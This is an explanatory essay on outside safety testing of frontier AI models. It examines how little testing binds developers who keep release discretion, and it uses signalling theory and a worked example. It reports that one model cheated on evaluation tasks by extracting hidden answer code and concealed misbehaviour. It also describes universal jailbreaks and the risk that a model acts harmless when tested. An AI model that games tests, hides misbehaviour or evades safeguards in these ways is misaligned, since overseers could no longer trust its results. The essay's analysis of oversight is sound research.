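# External testing of AI models when developers need not act on the findings

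## How outside testing works and who decides on release

Frontier developers are companies that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They often give external evaluators pre-deployment access, which means letting them use a model before its public release. An external evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. The tests cover dangerous abilities (such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon), the strength of the safeguards around the model, and the model's own conduct, including whether it deceives the people it works for.

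Safety testing depends on companies choosing to work with evaluators, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, similarly wrote in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to be useful, and that outside assessments complement but do not replace a company's internal safety processes and governance. Developers usually keep full release discretion, which is the freedom to release a model whatever evaluators have found.

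### The main evaluators

Five organisations come up repeatedly in this field.

- METR is a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own and reviews developers' risk assessments. It began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and METR took its present name in December 2023.
- Apollo Research tests for scheming, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend.
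- Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining how AI models behave and why.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests models' cyber abilities, safeguards and alignment. Until 2025 it was the AI Safety Institute.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests models for the federal government under voluntary agreements and concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

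Specialist groups also test models, including SecureBio in biosecurity and Irregular in cybersecurity. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline. METR takes no payment for its assessments but accepts model access and usage credits from developers, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

### One model from first test to release

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026 and has since released newer models. Sol is still a good example because OpenAI and several evaluators wrote about the same round of tests.

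The developer first picks its evaluators and agrees terms with them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the usual terms, under which assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, OpenAI reviews what they want to publish, and payment never depends on the result. For GPT-5.6, four private firms began attacking the safeguards on 3 June. METR, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and UK AISI ran their own tests.

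Evaluators then receive the model the public will get, or a version close to it. METR (2026) had the final checkpoint (a saved state of the trained model) and a "railfree" version with restrictions removed. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also gave written answers to a METR questionnaire about its safety practices. When UK AISI tested the safeguards, it could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the automated monitor that blocks harmful output, neither of which a real attacker would have.

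METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, which is far outside the range METR's tasks can measure. METR concluded that neither number was a robust measurement and relied on other evidence, some of it from OpenAI, to judge that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

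OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in UK AISI's pre-launch tests, Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for its predecessor. In every round of safeguard testing, the institute also found universal jailbreaks, which are single methods of attack that defeat a model's protections across many different requests. It often needed only hours to develop one. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks it knew about, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

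OpenAI staff then compiled an internal report on the safeguards, which informed a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI determined that the safeguards were sufficient for general release. The evaluators had supplied evidence, but the developer alone makes this decision. A single public document contains both OpenAI's decision to go ahead and UK AISI's expectation of more jailbreaks. Anthropic has described its own procedure in similar terms, writing in the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, that the testing had informed its deployment of the model.

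The US government affected the timing of the GPT‑5.6 release by asking OpenAI to begin with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, which OpenAI did on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to the arrangement as a lasting default and called it a short-term step towards broad availability within weeks. The models were on general release by 9 July.

At the last stage, publication, the developer summarises the evaluators' findings in a system card, the safety document it issues with a model. The summary need not match the evaluator's emphasis. METR listed cheating and concealing misbehaviour among Sol's "overt undesirable propensities". OpenAI also reported the cheating, but suggested it might reflect better instruction following and training for persistence. Readers could compare the two accounts because METR published its own, after OpenAI's communications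 and legal staff had approved the text. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions. It also warned the public not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

### How access grew

OpenAI says it has supported outside evaluations of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4. METR's list of its own evaluations begins with a March 2023 report on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Governments joined in August 2024, when the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. That autumn, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, each running independent tests of its biological, cyber and software-development abilities and its safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In May 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind,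 Microsoft and xAI to the developers whose models it tests (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*).

For most of this period, outside testing typically came late. Outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). But OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys developers on safety, that assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the launch candidates. Earlier checkpoints address only part of Apollo's objection. Some of the gravest risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. An evaluator who can only send prompts to the model cannot check whether it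 does.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tried a wider arrangement in which participating companies shared their most capable internal models and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies themselves and designed the exercise to recur at intervals, whether or not a release was imminent.

The larger change came that autumn. In September the heads of several frontier developers called for embedded evaluators, who are external evaluators working inside the developer with access to internal systems and staff. Developers also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs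 indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

The first major result appeared three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competing developers. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

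OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Between 2023 and the end of 2026, evaluators gained access to much more, and some gained firmer rights to publish, but developers still decided whether to release their models.

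### What a test reveals, and what agreeing to it reveals

An outsider who hears that a developer has given evaluators access to a model may conclude both that someone has checked the model and that the developer takes safety seriously, but each conclusion needs its own evidence.

A test yields real but limited information about a model. UK AISI describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and considers the science too young for evaluators to certify that a system is safe. Results also depend on the test setup. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites UK AISI tests in which a tenfold larger computing budget raised performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, with scores still climbing at the highest budget tried. METR's two figures for Sol differ by a factor of more than twenty, depending on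 how cheating is treated. These difficulties arise whatever the developer's motives, and the jailbreaks that UK AISI found in Sol's safeguards are real whether OpenAI invited the institute out of concern or for publicity.

Drawing conclusions about the developer requires a different kind of reasoning, which economists describe using the terms "cheap talk" and "costly signal". Suppose several people are selling used cars, some sound and some faulty, and buyers cannot tell which is which. Every seller says their car runs well. This is cheap talk, a statement that sincere and insincere speakers can both make because there is no penalty if it is false. Now suppose one seller promises in writing to pay for all repairs during the first year. That promise is a costly signal, an act that is informative because an insincere actor would lose more than they gained by it. The owner of a sound car expects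 few repairs, while the owner of a faulty one expects repair bills larger than any extra money the promise would bring in.

Economists call it pooling when all the sellers behave alike, so a buyer learns nothing about the cars from what the sellers do. They call it separating when the sellers behave differently, with only the owners of sound cars offering the guarantee, so a buyer can infer a car's condition from whether its seller offers one.

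How much a buyer can infer from a seller's willingness to let a mechanic inspect a car depends on what happens after a bad report. If the buyer will read the report and can walk away, the owner of a faulty car has good reason to refuse the inspection. But if the seller may cross out parts of the report and can complete the sale regardless, the owner of a faulty car can agree almost as readily as anyone else. This is true even if the mechanic is equally skilled and the inspection equally accurate in both cases.

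Outsiders can't see how an AI developer would act if safety conflicted with a profitable launch. A company's agreement to outside testing is evidence of this only to the extent that a company with little concern for safety would have refused. Anthropic says it invites evaluators because it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them, since some of the information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. That reason is sensible and may well be the true one, but a less scrupulous company could give it too.

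Several people close to external testing have worried that developers need not act on the findings. Hatheway, writing about a proposed federal review of new models, argued that review without consequence is not meaningful oversight and leaves the public relying on the discretion of a few executives. Apollo Research, which stood to gain from the new arrangements, warned in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they may achieve little if findings have little influence on decisions about frontier development.

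The two kinds of information are harder to separate in practice than with cars, because evaluators sometimes learn about the developer while testing the model. METR counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company monitored its internal use of Sol closely enough to catch misbehaviour and passed on the incidents it found. An embedded evaluator can learn much more about the developer. Such information is good evidence of a developer's present competence and openness, but weaker evidence of how it would treat an adverse finding if acting on it meant giving up a launch. An adverse finding is a result that counts against releasing the model as it stands or against the developer's safety claims. Evaluators cannot observe how the developer would respond until such a finding arises, and by then a developer that has promised nothing in advance is free to do as it likes.

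## Why access costs little when the developer may release anyway

A careless developer has little reason to refuse outside testing if it keeps full discretion over release. It gives the evaluators some staff time and computing power, which almost any developer can spare, and it can launch the model even if they find something bad. This reasoning comes from work in economics and international relations that predates the AI industry, on when people should believe a claim that the speaker would make whether or not it was true.

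### Signalling theory

Michael Spence introduced the modern theory of costly signals in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, employers can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive the applicant is. A less productive worker is worth 1 to an employer and a more productive worker is worth 2. Education makes nobody more productive, but less productive workers find it harder, so each unit costs them 1, compared with 0.5 for more productive workers.

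Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to earn an extra 1, so does not get the education. A more productive worker would have to spend only 0.75, so gets it. Employers can then infer productivity from education, even though the workers have learned nothing useful. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has the same effect. Below 1, both kinds of worker would get the education, and above 2 neither would. The method works because education costs the two kinds of worker different amounts. If employers instead charged every applicant the same fee, they would learn nothing about productivity, whatever the fee, because either both kinds of worker would find it worth paying or neither would.

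Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the founding paper on cheap talk, studies statements that carry no direct penalty, whether true or false. In its main example, an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. A decision-maker wants to choose an action that matches the number, while the adviser wants a somewhat higher action. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the chosen action and the one it wants. The adviser can still convey something if the two sides' interests are close. An adviser who wants the action to be 0.1 too high can credibly reveal whether the number is above or below 0.3, but nothing more precise. Once the gap reaches 0.25, the decision-maker has no reason to believe anything the adviser says. An AI developer's assurances are even harder to believe, because the developer wants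 outsiders to think it is careful whether or not it is.

Politicians face the same difficulty when they try to convince a rival state that they are serious. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways of doing it. Leaders can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands, for example by making a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking, which hurts them only if they fail to follow through. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff by either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. But the logic that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to hold in every real crisis, which Fearon acknowledged as a puzzle.

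Giving evaluators access to a model is a sunk cost, because the developer incurs it whatever the evaluators find. Sunk costs can reveal how much a leader cares about a disputed territory, since a leader who cares more will spend more. Access would reveal a developer's care in the same way only if careful developers valued a reputation for care more than careless ones do. There is no obvious reason to expect that, and a careless developer with more to hide might value that reputation more. A promise to delay release after an adverse finding would instead constrain what the developer does after the evaluation.

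Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They add two mechanisms to Fearon's two, both developed in Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020). Installment costs are paid in the future, as when a developer submits to continuing verification. Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the sender can recover them over time depending on what it does, as with investment in more interpretable models. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. A single round of testing is a sunk cost, and a permanent team of evaluators is an installment cost. If Quek's result carries over from foreign policy to companies, neither will make a developer's signal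 more credible when the cost is low.

CSET's list of ways to tie hands includes "public commitments to test and evaluate AI models". Such a commitment binds a developer to run the tests, and a developer that skips them has publicly broken its word. But it doesn't bind the developer to act on the results, so a company that gets alarming results and launches anyway has still kept its promise.

### A worked example

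An invented example shows how these ideas fit together. Two developers are each about to launch a model, and outsiders cannot tell which of them is careful and which is careless. A careful developer would hold back its model after a true adverse finding even if it had promised nothing. A careless one would not. All the figures are made up and are in the same arbitrary units:

- A reputation for care is worth 10 to either developer, perhaps through extra customers or lighter regulation.
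- Giving evaluators access costs 1.
- Delaying a launch costs 50.
- The careless developer faces an adverse finding 40% of the time.
- The careful developer faces a false alarm 5% of the time, and can recognize it as false.

If developers offer only access, each gives up 1 for a chance of gaining 10, so both agree. The careless developer then ignores any adverse finding and loses nothing more by doing so. Because both make the same choice, an outsider who thought each equally likely to be the careful one still has no reason to think otherwise.

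The result changes if access comes with an enforced duty to delay release after an adverse finding. Access itself costs 1 and a delay costs 50. The careful developer would have delayed for true findings anyway, so the duty adds to its costs only when there is a false alarm, which has a 5% chance. Its expected cost is 1 + (0.05 × 50) = 3.5. The careless developer would never have delayed by choice, so any adverse finding adds to its costs, and the chance of one is 40%. Its expected cost is 1 + (0.40 × 50) = 21. If a good reputation is worth 10, only the careful developer signs, so signing distinguishes it from the careless one.

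| Arrangement | Cost to careful developer | Cost to careless developer | Who agrees, for a benefit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access alone | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Access with enforced delay | 3.5 | 21 | Careful only |
| The same, but the careless developer faces a finding only 10% of the time | 3.5 | 6 | Both |
| Promise to delay, with a penalty of 10 for breaking it | 1.5 | 5 | Both |
| Promise to delay, with a penalty of 30 for breaking it | 2.5 | 13 | Careful only |

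An enforced obligation separates the developers when a + fD < V < a + pD, where V is the value of the reputation, a is the cost of access, D is the cost of delay, f is the careful developer's rate of false alarms and p is the careless developer's rate of adverse findings. Equivalently, (V − a)/D must lie between f and p. In the example, (V − a)/D is 18%, which lies between f at 5% and p at 40%.

The quality of the test therefore matters as much as the wording of the promise. If the test catches the careless developer only 10% of the time, that developer's expected cost falls to 6, below 10, so it signs too and the developers pool again. Real tests may well miss this much. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little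 time, all of which can make their work less rigorous. Apollo Research (2026) pointed out that a model that is capable of deception and can tell when it is being tested could appear harmless to evaluators and behave differently after release. A careless developer that has accepted a delay obligation would also have a motive to keep access brief and shallow, since it avoids a delay whenever the evaluators miss a problem.

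A test that does not separate careful developers from careless ones fails for a different reason. Suppose developers were obliged to delay release over any universal jailbreak, and every model had one, as GPT-5.6 did. A careful developer would have to delay every release, even when it judged the remaining risk small enough to launch. A careless developer would have to delay too, and neither would agree to the obligation.

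#### When a developer can break its promise

The example has so far assumed that somebody enforces the obligation. If the developer can instead break its promise and pay a penalty, a careless developer with an adverse finding will do so whenever the penalty is less than the 50 that a delay would cost. For such a penalty P, its expected cost of signing is 1 + 0.4P, which exceeds 10 only if P is greater than 22.5.

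A higher penalty is needed to make a developer wait once it has signed. If the penalty were 30, a careless signatory would pay it and launch, because 30 is less than 50. But a careless developer that foresaw this would not have signed, since its expected cost would be 13. A penalty between 22.5 and 50 can therefore show outsiders which developer is careful, even though it is too small to make a careless one keep its promise.

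In this example, embarrassment alone would not deter the careless developer from signing. Suppose the only consequence of breaking the promise is that the developer loses its reputation for care, worth 10. The careless developer's expected loss from signing is then 5, and it signs. Embarrassment would deter it only if the damage spread, for example because customers and regulators stopped trusting the developer's other promises.

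Patell and Guest (2026) reached a similar conclusion about governments in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They asked how the United States, if it acquired very powerful AI, could convince rival states that it would not use the technology to threaten their survival. For a binding promise to be convincing, the penalty for breaking it must exceed what even an aggressive government would expect to gain by doing so. Otherwise an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it had the technology, then break its word. Because the potential gains are so large, Patell and Guest think the necessary penalties may be much greater than the political damage a broken promise usually causes. A developer has far less to gain from a software launch, but one that expects to win a race to transformative technology might also be willing to accept a penalty.

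Patell and Guest also point out that standard signalling models treat an actor's character as fixed, when the people in charge and their aims change. A developer could be careful when it signs but have new managers, or more impatient investors, by the time the adverse finding arrives. If the penalty were 30, the new managers would pay it and launch. If it were above 50, they would wait even if they no longer cared about the reason for the promise. Evidence about a company's present attitudes does not protect against a later change in them.

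#### When careful developers refuse too

Refusing a delay obligation does not prove that a developer is careless, either. In the example, the careful developer would refuse if a delay cost more than 180, because the false alarms alone would then cost it more than 9. A delay could cost that much in a close race, where a few months lets a competitor take the market. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which applied signalling theory to AI companies earlier, describes the underlying problem as one of collective action, in which even well-intentioned companies cannot afford better practices on their own. With the other figures unchanged, an enforced obligation distinguishes the two developers only if a delay costs between 22.5 and 180.

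Giving testers access can also damage a developer's reputation, expose it to legal liability for dangers it knew about, or leak its secrets. Where these harms fall more heavily on careless developers, granting access is by itself some evidence that a developer is careful.

### What access can still tell outsiders

A defender of voluntary testing can accept this arithmetic and still object that the signal lies in how the developer responds to an adverse finding. Suppose a developer that has made no promise delays release after such a finding. In the example, a careless developer would not give up 50 to protect a reputation worth 10, so outsiders who see the delay can conclude that the developer is careful. Under an enforced obligation, a careless developer would have delayed too, so outsiders would have learned nothing new from the delay. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, in their CSET report, treated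 a voluntary delay as a costly signal, citing Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude until a rival had released something comparable.

The objection is correct but incomplete. A commitment lets outsiders identify a careful developer when it signs, instead of having to wait for its response to a finding. If a careful developer's models produced a true adverse finding once in every ten launches, outsiders would have to wait ten launches, on average, to see it delay by choice. With a signed obligation, they can tell careful developers from others before the first launch, even if the tests never find anything. In exchange, the careful developer loses an average of 2.5 per launch to false alarms.

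A voluntary delay is also hard to interpret, because companies postpone products for many reasons and a developer could present a convenient postponement as a sacrifice for safety. Outsiders need to know that there was a finding and that it caused the delay. Because reputations last, a careless developer also has a reason to delay a launch just to appear careful. If a single delay costing 50 earned it a reputation worth 10 on each of the next six launches, it would gain 10 overall, provided nothing exposed it in the meantime. Commitments have the same weakness, because signing one can also earn a reputation that outlasts the period it covers.

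Access was also once rarer, so a developer revealed more by granting it. According to the AI Lab Watch blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 but then seemed to have no special access for some time.

 

Suppose outsiders initially think a developer has a 50% chance of being careful, and that every careful developer grants access but only half of the careless ones do. If the developer grants access, outsiders should raise their estimate that it is careful to 67%. If every careless developer grants access too, the estimate should stay at 50%. As access becomes more routine, outsiders have more reason to wonder whether a developer that refuses is careless, although it might simply fear for its secrets.

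#### Findings about the model

Findings about a model are useful whatever the developer's motives for allowing the tests. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It based this view on a private version of the company's report and extensive other non-public data. METR had no power to make Anthropic act on this, but anyone who had relied on the company's own assessment now had a reason to reconsider it.

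Some of those readers have powers that evaluators lack. Legislators can impose duties on developers, and customers can switch to a competitor. METR's president told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed from AI systems (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A finding that a developer is free to ignore may still lead someone else to act if it reaches them in a usable form.

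#### Findings that change the developer's mind

A developer may also learn something that changes its decision about a release. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI estimated the worst a malicious user could do with it by training versions to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI says that outside assessors reviewed this work over several weeks and that their recommendations changed the final procedure. This is evidence that assessors can improve a developer's methods, but not that they can change its decision to release a model.

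In the worked example, test results can change even a careless developer's decision. Suppose the evaluators find a 30% chance of an accident that would cost the developer 200. The expected loss is 60, more than the 50 that a delay would cost, so the developer delays out of self-interest, and testing has prevented harm without any commitment. But if the developer would bear only 50 of the 200 and the public the rest, the developer's expected loss is 15, and it launches. Voluntary testing is thus most likely to change a careless developer's decision when the danger threatens the company itself rather than mostly other people.

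Access is also a weaker signal of a developer's care because testing is useful to the developer. METR charges nothing, so a developer can get expert scrutiny for little more than the effort of providing access. If the results are worth more to the developer than that effort, even a careless developer would want the testing, whether or not the public heard about it.

### The dispute over embedded evaluators

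These arguments apply to a commitment that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made in September 2026. The company would give embedded evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check that it kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's own staff.

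Critics doubted that access would be enough. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to ensure that the results of such evaluations are useful. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people." After Anthropic announced that METR's team had started, Aswad questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) whether the company's approach would create meaningful oversight.

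The most hostile response came from the newsletter writer SE Gyges, within days of Amodei's commitment. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answered its own question "No," partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank cannot opt out of legally required supervision, whereas METR's staff know that Anthropic could remove them if they proved too troublesome. Gyges argued that Anthropic could instead have signed a legal agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

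Gyges ranked this objection last, but it is the closest to the signalling argument. If a developer can end the arrangement whenever it likes, a careless developer risks even less by entering it. It can release the model despite an adverse finding and also prevent the next finding. Ending the arrangement would attract attention and embarrass the developer, but the worked example shows how large such a penalty may have to be before it deters anyone.

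Gyges considered METR's lack of independence more serious. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges regards the free use of models that METR accepts from developers as a form of payment. Gyges also traced part of METR's funding, through intermediaries, to a grant-making organization whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but conceded there was no proof that anyone intended the money to reach METR. METR also had only about 35 employees, some of whom didn't work on evaluations, while Anthropic had thousands.

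These complaints affect a different part of the worked example, the chance that a careless developer faces an adverse finding at all. Friendly or overstretched evaluators might miss problems or describe them gently, which would lower that chance from 40% towards 10%. But none of the ties Gyges lists shows that METR has softened a finding. Seven weeks after the article, METR published its disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold. This is some evidence that it has not softened its findings, although it agreed with the company on the more important question of whether the risk was low.

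In October, Anthropic partly addressed these issues by saying that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators, which spreads the work beyond METR's small staff. Adding evaluators makes it more likely that somebody will notice a problem, but it doesn't limit what Anthropic may do afterwards.

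The comparison with bank supervisors suggests a larger role than METR had earlier claimed for itself. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces a statement in which METR said that it had not meant to claim it was providing meaningful oversight or accountability, and that nobody should regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit. Its main aim was to develop the science of evaluation.

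Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, has defended access on similar grounds. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that talk of verifying and auditing developers is premature, because their claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. She thinks the field first needs much more evidence about that risk and about how companies manage it. In her view, evaluators should investigate as scientists do and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Competing companies could then learn from one another's safety methods, which they find hard to share in private for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from developing AI quickly, could help set standards.

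Cotra also argues that evaluators can address concerns about their closeness to the companies by publishing their evidence and methods. Other experts could then judge whether the evaluators did a competent job, and developers would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but would not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. How well this works depends on how much evaluators can publish. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff make complete openness impossible, and Anthropic heavily redacted METR's October assessment.

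Gyges and Cotra mostly judge access by different standards. Gyges asks whether embedded evaluators can restrain Anthropic, which they cannot do directly without authority over releases. Cotra asks whether they can help outsiders understand the risks, which they can do without that authority. Her defence succeeds even if a careless developer would have granted the same access, because it does not treat access as evidence of good character. But it does not support a developer that presents its openness to evaluators as proof that it will act on their findings.

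Some supporters of embedded evaluation want more than access and publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance research organization, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear escalation mechanisms. An escalation mechanism can specify whom evaluators should alert about a serious problem, but a developer that adopts one can still keep the final decision on release.

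## What access agreements oblige developers to do

An agreement between a developer and an external evaluator could require the developer to give the evaluator access to models, documents and people to talk to, or to let the evaluator publish. It could also require the developer to answer each finding by a deadline, either by acting on it or by giving reasons for declining (a required response), or to wait before releasing the model (a delay obligation). Required responses and delay obligations are both response commitments, which are promises made before testing about what the developer will do after an adverse finding.

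The publicly known terms of access agreements deal almost entirely with whether evaluators get access and what they may publish. Evaluators have won better terms on both over the past year. No known term obliges a developer to respond to a finding or delay deployment because of one, although some terms remain private.

### Who controls publication

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with the evaluators who test its models before release. Most of the duties in the excerpts fall on the evaluator. An evaluator may use its work for non-commercial research and publication if the text reveals no confidential information and OpenAI has approved it in writing. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit its reasons for refusing approval or the time it may take to decide.

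Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released when the evaluator wants to publish, along with anything the evaluator discovered by using that model. Suppose an evaluator finds in May that a model due for launch in June can carry out a serious cyberattack. The evaluator needs OpenAI's written permission to tell the public in May, when publicity might still affect the launch. If OpenAI releases the model in June, its outputs are no longer confidential on this ground, although the evaluator must still submit its text for approval. If OpenAI cancels the launch because of the finding, the finding stays confidential, and outsiders would not learn that a test had stopped the release unless OpenAI chose to explain. The same rule covers versions that never reach the public, such as the models with fewer safeguards that OpenAI gives to some evaluators.

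The contract's terms were also confidential, so an evaluator could not freely tell readers what it had agreed to. Under one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then OpenAI will usually have replaced the model. The excerpt also allows disclosures required by law or court order, as long as the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A legislature could therefore require evaluators to report dangerous findings, and the contract would let them comply.

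Developers have since accepted narrower control over what outside testers publish. For its risk assessment of early 2026, METR wrote a private report for each participating company. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

Under the October 2026 terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it kept the right to remove material from METR's reports before publication. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that this redaction right applies to certain sensitive findings, while METR describes it more broadly, as a right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR may disclose whether Anthropic has used the right and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material.

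Anthropic has no veto, but it can still remove the evidence behind a conclusion, as it did with much of the evidence in METR's first assessment under these terms. Readers therefore don't always get much more information than they would if Anthropic had a veto.

Six METR staff can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). They also have company hardware and office space.

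### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's four pilots are with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* groups the rules under six headings, covering the scope of the work, the secure on-site environment, oversight and disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, and publication. None of the headings mentions release decisions.

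The assignments differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment, their successors' alignment, or the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the limits of that run and the agreed access. There was only preliminary agreement on a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

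Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who "will use their findings to make safety improvements", according to an OpenAI statement that Mowshowitz quotes. The statement comes close to promising action, but it does not specify which findings OpenAI will act on, how soon, or whether it would delay a launch to do so. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

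Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The 2025 excerpts put no such limit on OpenAI's reasons for refusing approval.

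Apollo also may not publish what it learns in conversation on the speaker's word alone. If an OpenAI engineer mentions that a monitoring system failed for a week, Apollo can try to confirm this independently, perhaps from the system's records, or ask OpenAI for a formal attestation, a statement by the company that the information is correct. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

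Of the known terms, this one comes closest to requiring a response, because readers may find out if OpenAI refuses a request. But an attestation only confirms whether something happened. OpenAI could confirm that the monitor had failed, leave it unrepaired, and still comply with this term.

#### Transluce's pilot in detail

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in detail. For six weeks from early December 2026, Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices and examine the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after the main stage of training. They will assess how well those tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits the measure of success instead of doing the task properly.

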